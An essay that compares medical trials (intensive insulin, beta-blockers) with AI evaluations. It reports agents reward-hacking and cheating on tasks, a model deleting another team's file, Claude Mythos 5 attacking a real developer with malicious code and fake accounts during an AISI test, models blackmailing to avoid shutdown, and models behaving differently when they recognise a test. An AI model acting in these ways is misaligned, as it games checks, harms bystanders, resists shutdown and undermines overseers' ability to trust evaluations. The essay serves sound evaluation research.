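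A closer AI counterpart to the heart recording is a *low* benchmark score that a developer treats as proof of safety. That use assumes that an AI system can't help a novice unless it also does well on experts' questions. CONSORT-Surrogate calls the general form of this requirement *causal necessity*, meaning that a treatment has no effect on the outcome unless it also affects the proxy. The Active Site results give some reason to doubt the assumption here, since much of the apparent help came in the early steps, where a novice has to find out how to begin. A small, freely downloadable model might fail the virologists' questions and still be able to help with those steps.

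## Checking the setting: blood sugar control and artificial test environments

In 2001 doctors in Leuven, Belgium, reported that strict control of blood sugar had cut deaths in their intensive care unit by about 40 percent. They had randomly assigned patients and counted deaths rather than a proxy, so they avoided the main weaknesses of the evidence for hormone therapy and the heart rhythm drugs. Hospitals around the world adopted the treatment. When researchers tested it elsewhere, they found no clear benefit, and in the largest of the early trials more patients died with it than without.

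### The Leuven trial

Severely ill people often have high blood sugar, even without diabetes, because illness makes the liver release more sugar and makes the body respond less to insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Cohort studies had found that patients with high blood sugar were more likely to die, but for a long time doctors gave the problem little attention.

Greet Van den Berghe and her colleagues tested whether lowering blood sugar would save lives. According to Wiki Journal Club's *Leuven Surgical Trial*, they randomly assigned 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive care unit to one of two blood sugar targets. In the intensive group, nurses gave enough insulin to keep blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre, roughly the level of a healthy person before breakfast. In the conventional group, they gave insulin only when blood sugar rose above 215, and then aimed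 for 180 to 200.

Deaths in the unit fell from 8.0 to 4.6 percent, and deaths at any point in the hospital stay from 10.9 to 7.2 percent, according to *International recommendations for glucose control in adult non diabetic critically ill patients*. Patients in the intensive group also had fewer serious infections and less kidney failure, and came off breathing machines sooner. The researchers checked the results several times and stopped the trial early, which tends to exaggerate a benefit. Correcting for this lowers the relative reduction in deaths in the unit from 42 percent to the 32 percent given in *Outcome of Critically ill Patients Undergoing Mandatory Insulin Therapy*, which is still a very large effect for intensive care.

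All of this happened in one hospital. *Diabetes and cardiovascular disease* (2014), a statement by the Brazilian Diabetes Society, notes that 63 percent of the patients had just had heart surgery and only 13 percent had diabetes. A team of nurses adjusted the insulin with help from a study doctor who was not otherwise involved in the patients' care. They measured sugar in blood from an artery every one to four hours, using an accurate analyser. The unit also fed patients through a vein from the start. *Experimental and clinical evidences for glucose control in intensive care* reports that patients in the Leuven trials received about 120 grams of sugar this way in the first 15 hours and then 200 to 260 grams (about 50 to 65 teaspoons) a day, more than in any other major trial.

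Few of these details were passed on as the result spread. In 2004 the American College of Endocrinology recommended an upper limit of 110 for intensive care patients generally. *Intensive insulin therapy and mortality in critically ill patients* (Treggiari, Karir and colleagues, 2008) pointed out that hospitals throughout the world had adopted intensive insulin although only one randomized trial had shown a clear benefit, and most of that trial's patients had come from heart surgery.

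### Trials in other wards and hospitals

The Leuven group itself ran the next important test. In *Intensive insulin therapy in the medical ICU*, Van den Berghe, Wilmer and colleagues (2006) used the same blood sugar target in the same hospital, but treated patients with medical illnesses rather than those recovering from surgery. They enrolled 1,200 people they expected to need at least three days of intensive care. Slightly fewer patients died with intensive treatment, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

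Among patients who did stay at least three days, intensive treatment reduced deaths. Many doctors took this as confirmation of the first trial, and *Mean glucose during ICU admission is related to mortality* describes hospitals adopting the treatment because of the two Leuven trials. But doctors can't know at admission which patients will stay that long. The treatment can also affect length of stay, so comparing only long-stay patients loses some of random assignment's protection against bias. *Intensive Insulin Therapy in the Medical ICU*, a commentary for doctors, relayed a compromise of moderate control for three days and strict control after that. It called the plan reasonable but acknowledged that nobody had tested it.

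Other hospitals had less success. In a single-centre trial of 504 patients in a mixed medical and surgical unit, 36.6 percent of the intensive group died within 28 days, compared with 32.4 percent of the standard group. *Strict glycaemic control* gives a relative risk of 1.1 with an interval from 0.85 to 1.42, so the trial did not establish whether intensive control raised or lowered the risk of death. Two larger trials across several hospitals were also inconclusive.

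NICE-SUGAR, the trial that changed practice, enrolled 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals, mostly in Australia, New Zealand and Canada. In *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009) compared a blood glucose target of 81 to 108 mg/dL with a target of 180 or less. Within 90 days, 27.5 percent of the intensive group had died, compared with 24.9 percent of the conventional group (odds ratio 1.14, 95 percent confidence interval 1.02 to 1.28). Intensive control therefore led to about one extra death for every 38 patients treated. Finfer and colleagues recommended against the lower target. Chittock told Medical Xpress, in *New study set to change how critically ill patients are treated* (2009), that many professional organizations recommended very tight control and would now have to reconsider.

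### Why the results differed

Tight control combines drug treatment, feeding, measurement and nursing, and hospitals can differ in each. The table compares the two Leuven trials and NICE-SUGAR with TGC-fast, a trial that the Leuven group and other Belgian doctors published in 2023. Each pair of figures gives the intensive group first.

| Trial | Patients | Sugar by vein per day | Average or median morning blood sugar | Severe low blood sugar | Deaths |
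|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven 2001 | 1,548 surgical | 200–260 g | 104 and 155 | 5% and 0.8% | 7.2% and 10.9% (in hospital) |
| Leuven 2006 | 1,200 medical | About 200 g | 110 and 161 | 18.7% and 3.1% | 35.9% and 37.7% (90 days) |
| NICE-SUGAR 2009 | 6,104 mixed | About 24 g | 118 and 145 | 6.8% and 0.5% | 27.5% and 24.9% (90 days) |
| TGC-fast 2023 | 9,230 mixed | No intravenous feeding in the first week | 107 and 140 | 1.0% and 0.7% | 10.5% and 10.1% (90 days) |

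The third column suggests one explanation. Leuven's patients received a lot of sugar intravenously, and insulin may have saved lives by undoing harm from that feeding. NICE-SUGAR's patients received about a ninth as much, so insulin would have had less harm to undo. In a 2011 trial by the Leuven group, patients recovered sooner and had fewer infections when doctors withheld intravenous feeding for the first week, which supports this explanation. However, the 2006 trial used the same heavy feeding and found no clear benefit from insulin. Either feeding is only part of the explanation or that trial was too small to detect a moderate effect.

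The American College of Cardiology's *Normoglycemia in Intensive Care Evaluation–Survival Using Glucose Algorithm Regulation* (2013) considers it unknown whether the harm in NICE-SUGAR came from severe episodes of low blood sugar, generally lower sugar or the insulin itself. Severe episodes are the obvious possibility because they can injure the brain and strain the heart. ClinCalc's *NICE-SUGAR Brief Summary* (2013) calculates that intensive treatment caused a severe episode in one in 16 patients. But in the 2006 Leuven trial, severe episodes were nearly three times as common as in NICE-SUGAR, and overall deaths did not rise.

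Measurement error could have contributed. Some bedside meters read too high when a patient is anaemic, as many intensive care patients are. A nurse who trusts the reading may then give insulin to someone whose blood sugar is already low. Leuven used one type of accurate analyser, while NICE-SUGAR's hospitals used various devices.

The comparison groups also differed. The two groups' average blood sugar was 51 points apart in the first Leuven trial but only 27 points apart in NICE-SUGAR, because conventional care there was stricter. A smaller difference between groups could explain a smaller benefit, but not a harm.

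The difference between surgical and medical patients explains less of the conflict between the Leuven and NICE-SUGAR results than many doctors assumed. A later pooled analysis found a possible benefit in surgical units, but it included the Leuven trial, so it wasn't an independent check. In NICE-SUGAR, intensive treatment had somewhat worse results in surgical patients than in medical ones, although that difference could have been due to chance.

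TGC-fast tested the feeding explanation directly. Doctors withheld intravenous feeding from all patients for the first week, and nurses treating the intensive group followed a computer program that calculated the insulin dose and nearly eliminated severe low blood sugar. Intensive control made no difference to how long patients needed intensive care, and death rates were almost the same in both groups. These results are consistent with the original benefit coming from counteracting the feeding and the later harm coming from imprecise dosing. The trial doesn't prove either point, because it changed the feeding and the dosing together, and intensive care had improved in other ways since 2001. But it shows that a hospital that withholds early intravenous feeding has little reason to aim for 110, even if it can do so safely.

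### The same aim outside hospital

Two trials published in 2008 tested strict blood sugar control in people with type 2 diabetes who were living at home. Each enrolled more than 10,000 people at high risk of heart disease and measured control with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. ACCORD, in the United States and Canada, lowered HbA1c to 6.4 percent, compared with 7.5 percent under standard care. Its sponsor stopped the intensive treatment after about three and a half years because deaths were higher than under standard care (hazard ratio 1.22, interval 1.01 to 1.46). ADVANCE, in 20 countries, reached a similar level, 6.5 percent against 7.3 percent, but found no increase in deaths (0.93, interval 0.83 to 1.06) and less kidney disease.

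The two trials reached these similar numbers with very different treatments. ACCORD's doctors lowered blood sugar within months, using several drugs at once and much more insulin, and many patients gained a lot of weight. ADVANCE's doctors built treatment gradually around one drug, and their patients started with lower blood sugar. Severe low blood sugar was also far more common in ACCORD. Researchers have not established which of these differences mattered, and because the two intervals overlap slightly, chance may explain some of the disagreement. A doctor who knew only that a trial had achieved an HbA1c of about 6.5 percent could not have predicted whether more patients would die.

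### Listing what the setting contributed

Doctors who read the Leuven paper in 2001 could have listed the local features that might have produced the benefit, such as the intravenous sugar, the heart surgery, the dedicated nurses and the analyser, and checked which ones their own hospital shared. A surgical unit with the same feeding and nursing had good reason to copy the treatment, because patients might have died while it waited for more trials. A medical unit with ordinary meters and little intravenous feeding had much less reason. The sensible next step towards a guideline for every unit was a trial in several hospitals that differed on the listed features.

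Such a list can also suggest a better remedy. If insulin was mainly counteracting the feeding, doctors could get the same benefit by feeding patients less, without the risk of low blood sugar.

In a behaviour test of an AI system, the setting is everything the testers build around it, including its instructions, tools, obstacles and any other agents it works with. Changing one of these can change the result far more than moving from Leuven to Sydney changed the effect of insulin. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to satisfy an automatic check. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone cheated 94 percent of the time after they saw a teammate cheat successfully. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those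 with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A developer who tested only single agents could measure their cheating accurately but badly underestimate how often they would cheat in a team.

Instructions matter too, although less predictably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent on average, but stricter instructions appeared to increase it in four models. Some of those increases may be noise, because the study's 1,518 runs amount to one for each combination of model, task and instructions. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that instructions that work on one model will work on another.

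The way evaluators count cheating can make two settings look more different than they are. NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3 percent of its logs from a well-known set of cybersecurity tasks. Kouremetis reports a rate more than a hundred times higher, 37.1 percent, for the ordinary instructions, but that is a share of successful runs. As a share of all runs, it is about 15 percent, which is still far above NIST's figure. NIST also used an automated tool on old logs from a different mix of models, and it warns readers not to treat its figures as "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

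### What an average over 25 scenarios can hide

The security company Gray Swan tests AI agents in several settings in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

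Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0 to 19.5 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. A claim that AI agents cheat, or that they rarely do, is therefore not very informative unless it names the model. The highest and lowest rates are so far apart that a different choice of scenarios would be unlikely to reverse their order. Smaller gaps are less certain. The interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its upper end is close to the lowest Gemini 4 rate of 8.0 percent.

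Variation between scenarios matters as much to someone deciding whether to use a model, and the mean doesn't show it. A model that cheats every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has a mean cheating rate of 4 percent, as does a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A company should avoid the first model if its work resembles the bad scenario, but may otherwise be able to use it safely. Any company using the second model needs to check its work regularly. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment as well as the mean, and a buyer should start with the results for the environment closest to the intended use.

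The number of scenarios is also a poor guide to how many settings a test covers. A project inspired by Anthropic's work on misbehaving agents, *when agents prefer hacking to failure*, used 24 scenarios, but all were versions of one simple sorting task with different threats, difficulties and prohibitions. This is a good way to find out which pressures make an agent cheat at sorting, but it provides less evidence about how agents behave on other tasks than 24 different tasks would.

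Other tests have found different rates of cheating. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all its capability evaluations. On cybersecurity tasks, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, with the OpenAI models doing so more often. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. These tests used older models than the best performers on Gray Swan's tracker, so part of the difference may come from progress in the models rather than from the test setting. Separating the two would require running the same model through several organizations' tests.

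### When the AI system recognizes the test

Varying the tasks and tools doesn't change the fact that the system is being tested. Patients in a trial may take their pills more faithfully because researchers are watching, or report less pain because they expect to feel better. Researchers control for expectations by giving the comparison group a placebo, so that both groups expect the same. But a behaviour test measures an AI system's choices, which can depend directly on whether the system thinks the situation is real. A placebo can't correct for that, because every run takes place inside the test.

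Recognizing a test would not matter if the system behaved the same way regardless. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency *evaluation invariance* and argues that developers report awareness but not whether behaviour is invariant. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model during an automated audit of its behaviour, it found signs in 43 percent of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5 was 32 percent. But cheema finds almost no estimate of how the choices changed, so a reader can't tell whether to adjust the audit's results upward or downward, or by how much.

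An AI system may behave better in a test than in ordinary use if it suspects graders are watching, or worse if it thinks no real people are affected.

One response is to make tests harder to recognize. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built an environment that none of the models they tested could reliably tell apart from records of real use. They varied the kind of activity, the model's autonomy and whether it faced replacement, but still list evaluation awareness and the limited range of scenarios as limitations. A test also becomes less realistic as models improve, so evaluators have to check whether each new model can tell it apart from real use.

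### The AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on, as it normally did then, and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the live internet. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

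Nine runs out of 43 is 21 percent, with an interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent. But this is the rate for one challenge in one configuration, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI acknowledged its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Features that might have produced the result include the open internet access, the missing safeguards and the hacking contest format, in which the task is to attack things. AISI also said that the conditions don't reflect commercial use of the model. That is true of most of these features, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that the invited organizations also get Mythos 5 without the safety filters of Anthropic's public model.

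AISI then varied the setting to find out what had produced the behaviour, which nobody did with the Leuven result until years later. In October it published the results of replays in a simulated copy of the original challenge. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, which suggests that the problem was not a simple misunderstanding that clearer information would fix. The model also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

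The replays have their own weakness because their targets really were simulated. A critic could say the model was right about that, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model reasons that nothing is real. The July incident supports this advice, because the model had used the same kind of reasoning about people who did exist. Since the belief that nothing is real led the model to attack real people too, it can't be a reason to ignore the attacks on simulated ones.

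Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement is due to better training and how much to greater awareness of being tested. Settling the question would require comparing how the newer models behave in tests they recognize and in tests they don't.

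The incident also exposed a conflict between realism and safety that doctors seldom face. A hospital trial is realistic without special effort because it takes place in a real hospital. An AI test becomes more realistic when the agent can reach the real internet, but that access put the maintainer at risk. AISI has since tightened its controls and no longer gives agents open internet access by default. This was clearly necessary, but it makes the tests more artificial, so evaluators will have to get more of their evidence about real behaviour from monitoring AI systems in ordinary use.

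### What one scenario can establish

The best-known behaviour test is still a single scenario from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. An AI agent managing a fictional company's email read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and leading models from other developers did so at similar or somewhat lower rates. Many news reports presented this as what AI does when somebody threatens to switch it off.

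The researchers had been more careful. They said they knew of no such behaviour in real use, had deliberately left the model few other options, and might have made the situation look staged by placing so much important information side by side. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to state whether it thought the scenario was real. It blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs in which it said the scenario was real and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was a test. The two groups of runs may differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean experiment. Still, Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it said it was in a test, whereas Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that its targets were not real.

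Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on scheming AI resembled the ape language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read human abilities into striking anecdotes. They asked for control conditions and for less language that implies motives. The blackmail study partly meets the first request. The researchers ran versions without the threat or the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, and when they removed both, the models almost never misbehaved. But those versions were set in the same fictional office.

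The usual defence of such studies is that one scenario is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. UK AISI made this argument about the July incident in August, when it was still unsure what the agent had believed. It wrote that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and argued that this alone deserved attention. This limited argument is sound. Anyone who had claimed that a leading model would never blackmail a person, or never attack a bystander, had to give up the claim. A developer can also start looking for causes and adding safeguards before anyone knows how often the behaviour occurs.

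How much the argument proves depends on what happened in the scenario. If a model treats a staged office as fiction, the test shows only that it can write a blackmail message in a story, which was already clear. The AISI incident is stronger evidence of a real danger than the blackmail study, because the people were real and the testers had not set out to provoke an attack on them. Researchers who reword a scenario enough times could probably get almost any behaviour from almost any model, so a report should state how many versions they tried and how many failed to produce the behaviour.

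A possibility finding doesn't establish a rate for any other setting, but developers need rates to choose between models or decide how closely to supervise one. The first Leuven trial was also a possibility finding in this sense. It gave good evidence that intensive insulin can save lives in a surgical unit that feeds patients heavily through a vein and monitors them closely, and no later trial has refuted that.

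## Checking whether the result is still current: heart attack care and AI coding tools

A result that holds for the right people, on the right measure and in the right setting can still go out of date when something else changes. This took decades for results on beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen by blocking adrenaline, but less than a year for results on AI coding tools.

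### Beta-blockers before and after artery-opening treatment

The early trials of beta-blockers in heart attack survivors took place before doctors routinely reopened the blocked artery. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results of these trials. In one trial, 7.2 percent of patients taking propranolol died, compared with 9.8 percent on placebo. In another, timolol cut repeat heart attacks from 20.1 to 14.4 percent. A pooled analysis in the late 1990s estimated that long-term use reduced deaths by 23 percent, and guidelines recommended lifelong treatment for almost every survivor.

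Heart attack care then changed. Doctors now reopen the artery as soon as they can, which saves heart muscle that earlier patients would have lost, and they prescribe statins and stronger drugs against clotting. The newer trials also sort patients by *ejection fraction*, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out. A value of 50 percent or more is normal, and 40 to 49 percent is mildly reduced. Nobody disputes that beta-blockers help patients below 40 percent, so the newer trials left those patients out.

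Two groups of researchers then pooled the individual patients' data. Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues (2025), in *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction*, analysed the patients with normal heart function, and Rossello, Prescott and colleagues (2025), in *β blockers after myocardial infarction with mildly reduced ejection fraction*, analysed the rest. (The figure for REBOOT's size is the number of its patients in these two analyses.)

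| Trial or analysis | Patients | Ejection fraction | Main outcome | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI, 2024 | 5,020 | 50% or more | Death or heart attack | 0.96 (0.79–1.16) |
| REBOOT, 2025 | 8,438 | Above 40% | Death, heart attack or hospital stay for heart failure | 1.04 (0.89–1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK, 2025 | 5,574 | 40% or more | Death, heart attack, unplanned artery procedure, stroke, heart failure or dangerous heart rhythm | 0.85 (0.75–0.98) |
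| Pooled, normal function | 17,801 | 50% or more | Death, heart attack or heart failure | 0.97 (0.87–1.07) |
| Pooled, mildly reduced function | 1,885 | 40–49% | Death, heart attack or heart failure | 0.75 (0.58–0.97) |

The old result no longer holds for patients with normal heart function. Among those who took no beta-blocker, only 3.6 percent died over a median of 3.6 years, so the drugs now have far fewer deaths to prevent. The relative benefit has also disappeared. The hazard ratio for death was 1.04, with an interval (0.89 to 1.21) that excludes the 23 percent reduction found in the older trials. The drugs still seem to help patients with mildly reduced function, but that finding is based on only 235 events and its interval nearly reaches 1.

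REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK had different results, and the reasons are uncertain. *Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* points out that more of BETAMI-DANBLOCK's patients had mildly reduced heart function, 15 percent compared with 12 percent in REBOOT. That difference explains almost none of the gap, because if the drugs had the pooled effect in each kind of patient, both trials should have found a hazard ratio of about 0.94. The same review notes that BETAMI-DANBLOCK's patients took other modern heart drugs 10 to 30 percent less often, which may have left more room for beta-blockers to help. BETAMI-DANBLOCK also counted more kinds of event, though *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* attributes its benefit mainly to fewer heart attacks. Some of the gap may be chance, since the two trials' confidence intervals overlap.

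The early trials could still have been right about the patients they studied. Beta-blockers may do less for a heart that has lost less muscle. Or they may always have helped mainly patients with badly damaged hearts, who probably made up a larger share of patients when arteries stayed blocked. In that case, only the mix of patients has changed. Telling these explanations apart would require a trial that left arteries blocked, which no ethics committee would allow.

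Guidelines have been slow to respond. The 2025 American guidelines noted REDUCE-AMI but still strongly recommended early beta-blockers for all patients without a specific reason to avoid them. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, called for a change. He is one of REDUCE-AMI's investigators, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the evidence has become stronger since those guidelines appeared. REDUCE-AMI alone could not rule out a reduction in deaths and heart attacks as large as 21 percent. For the pooled analysis, which has a different main outcome, the largest reduction still plausible is 13 percent.

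A patient who has already taken the drug for years needs separate evidence about stopping. In ABYSS, a trial of 3,698 such patients, those who stopped had more deaths, heart attacks, strokes and hospital stays for heart problems combined (hazard ratio 1.16, interval 1.01 to 1.33). In a second trial, SMART-DECISION, stopping was acceptably safe. When researchers pooled the two trials and counted only deaths, heart attacks and hospital stays for heart failure, the hazard ratio was 1.01 (0.83 to 1.23). So stopping is probably safe for most stable patients, though there is some doubt about hospital stays for other heart problems.

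### A slowdown in early 2025

METR ran a randomized trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on large, mature open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and were paid $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

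The researchers measured the effect as

*change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1*

so that −50 percent would mean half the time. The result was +19 percent, with an interval from +2 to +39. (The raw averages gave +34 percent, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts.)

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Experts in economics had predicted savings of 39 percent, and experts in machine learning 38 percent. The interval barely excludes no effect, but it is far from all of these estimates.

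Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well, which fits the researchers' warning that the result might not hold for unfamiliar code or later models.

### The second study and its missing tasks

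In August 2025 METR began a larger study with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (interval −38 to +9 percent), and the new ones took 4 percent less (−15 to +9). Both intervals include zero. In February, METR (2026) judged the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

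An invented example shows how this biases the estimate. A developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time on five and makes no difference to the other five.

1. If she submits all ten, her tasks average 1.5 hours with AI and 2 hours without, and the study correctly finds a saving of 25 percent.
2. Suppose she holds back three of the tasks that AI would halve, because she might have to do them by hand. The seven she submits average 1.7 hours with AI and 2 hours without. The study now finds a saving of 14 percent.
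3. A colleague for whom AI halves every task refuses to join. The true saving across the two developers is about 38 percent, but the study still finds 14 percent.

Random assignment can't correct this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit. The 14 percent figure is accurate for those seven tasks but a poor estimate for the developers' work overall. The bias also grows as the tools improve. If developers held back every task that AI speeds up, the study would show no saving, however good the tools became.

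Some developers also submitted tasks but didn't finish them when AI was forbidden, and one finished none of those tasks. This undermines the comparison, because the tasks people complete without AI may be the easier ones. Other developers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any single task had taken.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds on the time AI saves. That depends on developers having held back the tasks where AI would save the most time, and the first study showed that they can badly misjudge AI's effect on their work. If their expectations were unrelated to the real savings, holding tasks back would not bias the result. TFD (2026) checked this with METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI reduced the time taken by 12 percent on tasks where the developer had expected to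 save at least an hour, and by 5 percent on the others. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of where AI helps, but this is only a hint, because TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a large difference, and reports no uncertainty. A rough correction for the missing tasks and people, deliberately generous to AI, raised the overall saving from 6 to 20 percent.

### Why the later data do not refute the first result

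The two studies tested different things, because by late 2025 many developers had moved from asking for suggestions to giving whole tasks to agents such as Claude Code. A slowdown with the tools of early 2025 and a speed-up with those of late 2025 can both be real, just as propranolol may have saved lives when arteries stayed blocked.

The returning developers' estimates suggest a real change. Judging from the two intervals, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in forty. Holding tasks back can't easily explain the gap either, since that makes AI look less useful. But six of the original sixteen developers did not return, and those who did may have been better suited to AI. The first study may also have had some selection bias. Becker and colleagues noted at the time that people who relied heavily on AI might have been less likely to sign up.

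Readers have still both overstated and understated the second study's result. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects posts that presented the study as proof of an 18 percent productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes the estimate for returning developers as "essentially unchanged", although it went from 19 percent more time to 18 percent less.

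### What METR has tried since

In July 2026, METR (2026) still considered it very difficult to accurately compare researchers with and without AI. Its substitutes are easier to run but provide weaker evidence. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. They put the figure at 1.3 for March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. This is a reason to distrust the other answers, though not a direct contradiction, because the respondents did other kinds of work and the survey asked about value rather than speed. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce to estimate that AI had more than doubled their research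 output, but some of his colleagues disagree.

METR also looked inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't use the assessment to work out for themselves how much has changed since the trials.

Another approach is to compare firms instead of individuals. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but when firms used AI agents, slower code review offset much of the gain. Such a study doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but the firms that have not yet adopted it become fewer and more unusual every year.

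The most promising redesign is the pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Everyone had eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design kept participants from holding back tasks and didn't require anyone to work without AI. Medical researchers similarly test a new drug against the standard one when withholding treatment would be unacceptable. Neither kind of study shows how the two options compare with no treatment or no AI, and METR's pilot covered only one task.

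### Trial length and release pace

METR published that pilot on 30 November 2026, when Fable 5 was already two versions behind. *Vibe Check* (Parrott and Shipper, 2026) had reviewed Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had reviewed its successor two weeks before the pilot appeared.

The Active Site laboratory trial had the same problem on a larger scale. It took four people more than a year in all, and four leading models came out during the weeks of laboratory work alone. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days to evaluate it before release, and used five tasks. A heart drug trial takes much longer, but beta-blockers and heart attack care changed little during the three and a half years that REDUCE-AMI followed its patients.

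Benchmarks that a computer marks, and most automated behaviour tests, cost a lot to build but little to rerun, so unlike drug trials they can easily be repeated on each new model. But repeating them is not always informative. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, running it again adds nothing, and a newer model may recognize a behaviour test that an older one took for real.

Tests that need human judgement are in between. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to automate the judging of whether an AI's freelance work is good enough for a client. The researchers adjusted an automated judge until it accepted 3.3 percent of older models' work, the same share that human judges accepted. It then accepted far too much of two newer models' work, so each new model still needs human judges.

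Uplift studies are hard to repeat. Each repeat needs new participants, and METR expects such trials to become more expensive, because doing a task without AI takes ever more extra work. Eventually people may refuse to work without AI for any reasonable pay. Medical trials seem to have less trouble recruiting. Nearly half the eligible patients joined REDUCE-AMI, perhaps because patients can't feel a beta-blocker preventing a heart attack, while developers notice the loss of an AI agent within minutes.

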